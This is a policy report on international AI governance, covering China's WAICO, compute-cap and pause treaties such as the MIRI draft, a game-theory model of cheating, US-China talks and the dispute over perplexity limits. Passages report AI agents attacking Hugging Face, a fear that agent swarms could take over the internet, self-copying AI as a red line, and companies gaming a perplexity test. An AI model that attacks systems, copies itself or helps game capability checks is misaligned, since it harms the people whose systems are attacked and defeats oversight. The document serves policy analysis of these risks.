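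Companies may protect their secrets by refusing to give the researchers access to their models. The group suggested matching access to the task. Researchers can develop many tests with the same kind of access that ordinary customers have. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights, but an older model may be good enough. Safety researchers might also learn less away from the companies that build the newest models, so the group proposed that some also hold posts at those companies.

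The joint efforts that exist so far are much smaller than CERN, which costs its members more than a billion Swiss francs a year. In July 2025 the British testing institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with partners including Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic. The project gives grants to separate teams instead of running a common laboratory. The international network of institutes develops tests jointly, but its members keep their own staff and computers.

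### China's organisation and America's refusal

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back, a clear reference to American chip controls. It also supported systems for testing AI and assessing its risks, and UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, but China did not offer to open Chinese developers to foreign inspectors.

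China later proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is outside the UN. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. António Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and its headline leaves out earlier intergovernmental work on AI, but WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters and members.

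China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders. None of these five countries is home to a leading frontier developer. At the opening of the accompanying conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. In this respect China's plans resemble the Collaborative more than an inspectorate. China could in principle make such help conditional on following safety rules, but its stated aims are cooperation and development.

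The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI altogether. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to see AI mainly as an opportunity and to cooperate with other free-market economies. On 23 September, at the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of frontier AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

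China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China risks little by taking this position while the United States blocks any body with real powers. Accepting inspections of its own data centres would be stronger evidence that China is open to oversight. The United States is also less opposed to cooperation than it sounds, because it has agreed to a channel with Beijing for AI incidents. It seems to accept narrow deals between governments more readily than institutions in which every country has a vote.

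The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, lets every country speak but gives none of them power over developers. At that meeting, Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" (Zhang, 2026, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*). China's representative wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and said that no country should have to take sides when choosing AI products. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027.

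### Who was left out

The main international texts of 2023 came from small groups. The G7, which wrote a code of conduct, has no members from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. The Bletchley group was broader, but its 28 countries included only three from Africa (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two from Latin America (Brazil and Chile). Russia, South Africa, Mexico and Pakistan were among the countries absent. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent non-UN initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of them.

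Excluding countries from rule-making affects enforcement as well as fairness. A country that had no say in a rule may see it as a way for rich countries to protect their lead, and may refuse to punish others for breaking it. It may also host data centres or companies seeking to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. However, most of the countries left out in 2023 could not have trained a frontier model. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China another 15%. An agreement between those two would therefore cover most of the immediate danger, though nearly all other countries would have no vote.

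Wider membership has slowed the process, though mostly before the experts started work. The Bletchley governments had an interim scientific report within about six months. UN members agreed to create a scientific panel in September 2024 but did not settle its terms until August 2025, and its first report came out in July 2026. The writing took only three months, according to the Chinese-language *International community calls for an inclusive AI governance system* (Wang and Chen, 2026). The panel also took only about ten weeks to assess the Hugging Face break-in. Much of the delay therefore came from setting up the panel and should not recur with future reports.

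Standards are different because members have to negotiate each new version, and formal standards bodies already struggle to keep up with new models. Ho and colleagues suggested that small groups of leading states might have to deal with urgent risks first, but acknowledged that countries left out at the start may be harder to recruit later. FATF has only 40 members but influences other countries too, because its lists hurt countries whether or not they helped write the rules. A small group setting AI standards would need similar influence, and would have much less of it without the United States or China.

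## Treaties that cap or pause frontier training

Standards and inspections let developers keep building more powerful models if they follow the rules. The strictest proposals of 2023 would have made developers stop, either for a few months or until someone could show that continuing was safe. Such a stop depends entirely on companies and countries choosing to comply, because any that kept training could gain a lead over those that stopped.

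### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nearly 32,000 people have signed it. Laboratories could keep selling existing products and continue their other research. During the pause, they would write shared safety protocols, which would have to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Independent experts would audit the protocols. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

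The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested using training compute as a measure, without naming a figure. The institute cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. It also thought AI companies might privately welcome a pause, because a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure to compete.

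No leading developer publicly joined the pause, and nobody could have verified compliance if one had. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Outsiders could not tell whether this was restraint or the usual gap between models. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

### A cap and a monopoly

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) proposed a permanent cap. Countries would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for civilian and military purposes. Developers of systems between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to show that they had safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence,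 regardless of the compute used.

This cap was well below the frontier of the time. Google had used about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train PaLM in 2022, so on a literal reading it would have had to delete the model. Miotti expected countries to lower the cap further at yearly meetings in Geneva as algorithms improved.

The treaty is much vaguer about enforcement. Each country would report its own large stocks of advanced chips and promise to negotiate about admitting independent evaluators and creating an agency to check compliance. Countries would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. The draft sets no penalties. It would come into force after only two countries had ratified it, even if neither developed frontier AI. Its most practical proposal is for governments to regularly rehearse stopping a training run or cutting off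 access to a dangerous model.

A month earlier, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, had proposed a similar cap with one exception. An international laboratory called MAGIC would be the only place allowed to train advanced AI. It would have no internet connection and might be located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would undergo background checks and face prison for leaking secrets. They would start with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to stronger ones only after proving each step safe. Companies outside the consortium could still make narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection.

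Member countries would require cloud companies to block any other training run above a threshold (the group suggested 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP). They would also deny AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules, which is a clearer penalty than anything in Miotti's treaty. The group assumed almost all AI companies rent their computers, but a company that owns its data centres, such as Google, would be policing itself.

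Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether governments would accept their proposal. *Taking control* (2023), which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, suggests a route to adoption in which the United States and the United Kingdom begin by capping training at home, the first country to do so drafts a treaty, and MAGIC then enforces the cap worldwide.

### The drafts of 2025

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a far more detailed agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI much smarter than humans until people know how to control it, which the researchers think could take decades.

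The proposal sets the same cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Within 120 days, countries would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared buildings open to inspectors. If each H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the cap, so anyone cheating would have to link many hidden groups together.

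The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise let ever smaller groups of chips produce dangerous models. Governments would ban or supervise work on more efficient training and on faster AI chips. They would interview former AI researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep a cap effective.

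| | Miotti | Hausenloy and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP outside the consortium | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for retraining older models |
| What remains legal | Less powerful systems, with safeguards above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | Narrow AI | Existing models, small training runs and approved uses such as self-driving cars |
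| Who enforces it | National governments, and an agency they have yet to negotiate | Member countries and cloud companies | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body |
| Penalties | None | Loss of access to chips and chipmaking equipment | Sanctions, surrender of chips, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes |
| How a country leaves | Six months' notice | Not specified | Twelve months' notice, during which it gives up its large groups of chips |

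The MIRI draft has the strongest penalties of the three, but its council could not impose them on either founding member, the United States or China. The council decides by consensus, so either country could block a special inspection of a suspected site on its territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The remaining means of enforcement is a clause that lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence. The member should normally try sanctions first, but it may then sabotage or bomb data centres, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. This is a serious threat to a small country, but it would be an extremely dangerous way for two nuclear powers to settle a dispute about how chips were being used.

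Other campaigners wanted to limit what AI does instead of how much computing it takes. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI behaviour and uses that are never acceptable. Its suggested prohibitions included AI systems copying themselves without permission and AI control of nuclear weapons. More than 200 prominent people signed it. The call asked for strong enforcement but left the details to negotiators, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any red lines. Although red lines are easier to explain to voters than a FLOP count, they are harder to enforce before a disaster, because an inspector can count operations but cannot prove that a model will never copy itself.

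### When the threat to resume is enough

Between great powers, the main penalty for breaking a cap is that the other side starts training again. A repeated game shows when this threat is enough to deter cheating. In each round, two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A country that cheats in secret gets 5 a round while its rival gets 0. Once the rival finds out, both race in every later round. The threat is credible because a country that knows the other is racing does better by racing too, getting 1 instead of 0.

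Let d be the value of the next round relative to the present one. If d is 0.8, a gain of 1 in the next round is worth 0.8 now. Holding back for ever is then worth

3 + 3d + 3d<sup>2</sup> + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

If the rival discovers the cheating after one round, cheating earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. This is worth 5 + d ÷ (1 − d), where d is the value of the next round relative to the present one. Restraint is worth at least as much when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, so d must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes two rounds, cheating earns 5 twice, the condition becomes d<sup>2</sup> ≥ 0.5, and d must be at least about 0.71. If discovery takes k rounds, the condition is d<sup>k</sup> ≥ 0.5, so a party that could hide its cheating for eight rounds would hold back only if it valued the next round at least about 92% as much as the present one.

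With d at 0.8, for example, restraint is worth 15. Cheating is worth only 9 if the rival notices after one round, but 16.8 if the rival takes four rounds to notice. If inspectors have a fixed chance p of finding the cheat after each round, restraint holds when d ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + p). That requires a d of at least 0.67 when the chance is one in two and 0.91 when it is one in ten, so better monitoring can make up for some impatience.

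States have sometimes cheated on arms control treaties for long periods without being detected. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme that Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. States can also be slow to respond once they discover a violation. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not withdraw until 2019.

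### What the game leaves out

The most important thing this calculation omits is the chance of gaining a lead that the other side can never reverse. Suppose d is still 0.8, and one round of secret training has a 10% chance of giving the cheat a permanent advantage worth 100. Otherwise, the rival notices and the cheat gets the 9 calculated above. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 9 = 18.1, more than the 15 from restraint, even though the rival is certain to find out after a single round. With these numbers, cheating is worth more than restraint if the chance of a permanent advantage is above about 7%.

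Scher and colleagues would dispute the figure of 100. They argue that a country racing to superintelligence would lose control of it and perish with everyone else, so it would gain nothing by cheating. If both governments believed this, they would prefer restraint to cheating, and a cap would need little enforcement. If one government thought its scientists could control the result, the threat to resume training might not deter it at all. A cap's enforceability therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about the danger, which inspectors cannot verify.

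The game also assumes that nobody makes mistakes, but in reality one false alarm could end the agreement for good. If countries instead resumed training for only a few rounds and then returned to the cap, mistakes would do less damage, but cheating would also carry a smaller penalty.

A known end date also encourages cheating. In the last round, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so both cheat, and because they expect this, they have less reason to hold back in the round before. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how arms-control and environmental treaties end and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Finke recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organisation works out when developers could safely do more, after which countries would raise the cap in steps. A country could leave early in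 extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Unless countries can switch off one another's chips, Finke expects reputation to be great powers' main reason to comply.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody can yet verify a cap, since methods that require little trust are still years away. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors can monitor the chips in person until better technology arrives. This is reasonable for large, known data centres. But Scher and colleagues also set a 120-day deadline for finding every group of more than 16 H100s, which looks far too optimistic while nobody tracks most existing chips.

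In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the pause proposed in 2023 would have come too early. He asks what developers would have done with the extra time, and compares studying that year's models for alignment problems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more instructive and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues worry more about waiting too long. They argue that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another, and that chips and secret data centres will have spread further by then. Both arguments have some force, but neither side can say in advance when models will be advanced enough to study but not yet too dangerous.

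Other countries might catch up during a pause, though the Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for that. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. By those estimates, a six-month pause by American companies alone would use up most of that lead. Scher and colleagues want every country to join because they estimate that, even if the United States and China made a pact, others would catch up in a couple of years.

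A cap would also concentrate power. MAGIC would control the most valuable technology in the world, and its members would have few alternatives if they disliked its decisions. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement for every other country without a vote. Scher and colleagues respond that without an agreement, one to ten people at a private company might control superintelligence. They may be right that this would be worse, but that does not justify leaving the other members without a vote. Adding members to the council would help, though each new member would also have a veto.

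The lost benefits are harder to estimate. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many preventable deaths. Supporters of a cap point out that existing models and specialised medical systems would remain available. But some of the benefits may depend on stronger general-purpose models, and a longer halt would keep those benefits from more people.

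The hardest objection to answer is that a party that cheats could gain a decisive advantage, which no later punishment could undo. The best reply is to make cheating slow. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large groups of chips, or move important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them. A government would give a rival such power over its economy only if it were very frightened of AI.

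### A binding treaty with weak enforcement

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, but it does not limit training. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, but China has not signed.

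The convention requires governments to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people ways to complain, and consider whether to ban particular uses. It does not cover national defence or most research and development before release, which is when frontier developers train their models. Governments must deal with risks from private companies but can choose how.

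Each country reports to a conference of the members on what it has done, and the members settle disputes by negotiation. The conference can discuss a poor report but cannot fine anyone, inspect a data centre or suspend trade. The convention is legally stronger than the Bletchley Declaration, and courts in some countries may take it into account. But an AI company that ignored it would face no penalty unless its own government had passed a law applying it.

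### Talks between the United States and China

Any cap would need both the United States and China, which have begun to talk about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, although their officials had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel during Xi's visit to the United States that week, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

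Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work.

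None of this limits training, and no one could violate "minimum guardrails" until they are defined. The politics also remain difficult. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described how the two leaders differed on the day of the summit, and the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just beforehand.

The channel could still help a later agreement. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, officials could explain before Beijing treated it as an attack. This would reduce the false alarms that could destroy a cap. Scher and colleagues imagine reaching their agreement in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders and research on verification. Later the countries would share confidential information about their most important systems and notify each other before very large training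 runs. Advance notice would be a sensible next step, because it would give each side a specific claim to check without requiring either to stop training.

### Companies' plans to slow down

The leading companies now propose to slow development themselves. Amodei's essay of September 2026 gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Under his three-step plan, companies let in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

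In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because careful developers could make it safe. The essay instead proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles and hoped to formalise them over time. These steps are voluntary, so Anthropic could drop them and its rivals do not have to follow.

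Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. They name no outside body in their essay to check compliance.

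In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A limit on the rate of progress could benefit whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. That is a good reason for governments to set the limit, but it does not show that a limit is unnecessary.

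### The dispute over perplexity

A limit on capability needs a way to measure it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

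OpenAI measures loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief, this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has one clear advantage over a compute cap. Regulators would not have to keep revising the limit as companies find more efficient ways to train, because any improvement in a model's predictions would still count towards it.

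Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own loss figures on 4 December and raised objections to a perplexity limit. Each company tests on its own code, so the figures can't be compared between companies. Loss also measures only the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, because o1 improved through later reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that companies under a perplexity limit would put more effort into that later stage, which "may be a more dangerous path".

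An outside tester could make the companies' results comparable by giving every company's models the same secret text. However, a company under such a limit would want its model to predict badly, and it could easily cheat by leaving most computer code out of the first stage of training and adding it after the test. The tester would therefore need to see the whole training process, including the reinforcement learning. Kaplan's post proposes evaluators inside the companies, who could do this if the companies gave them enough access.
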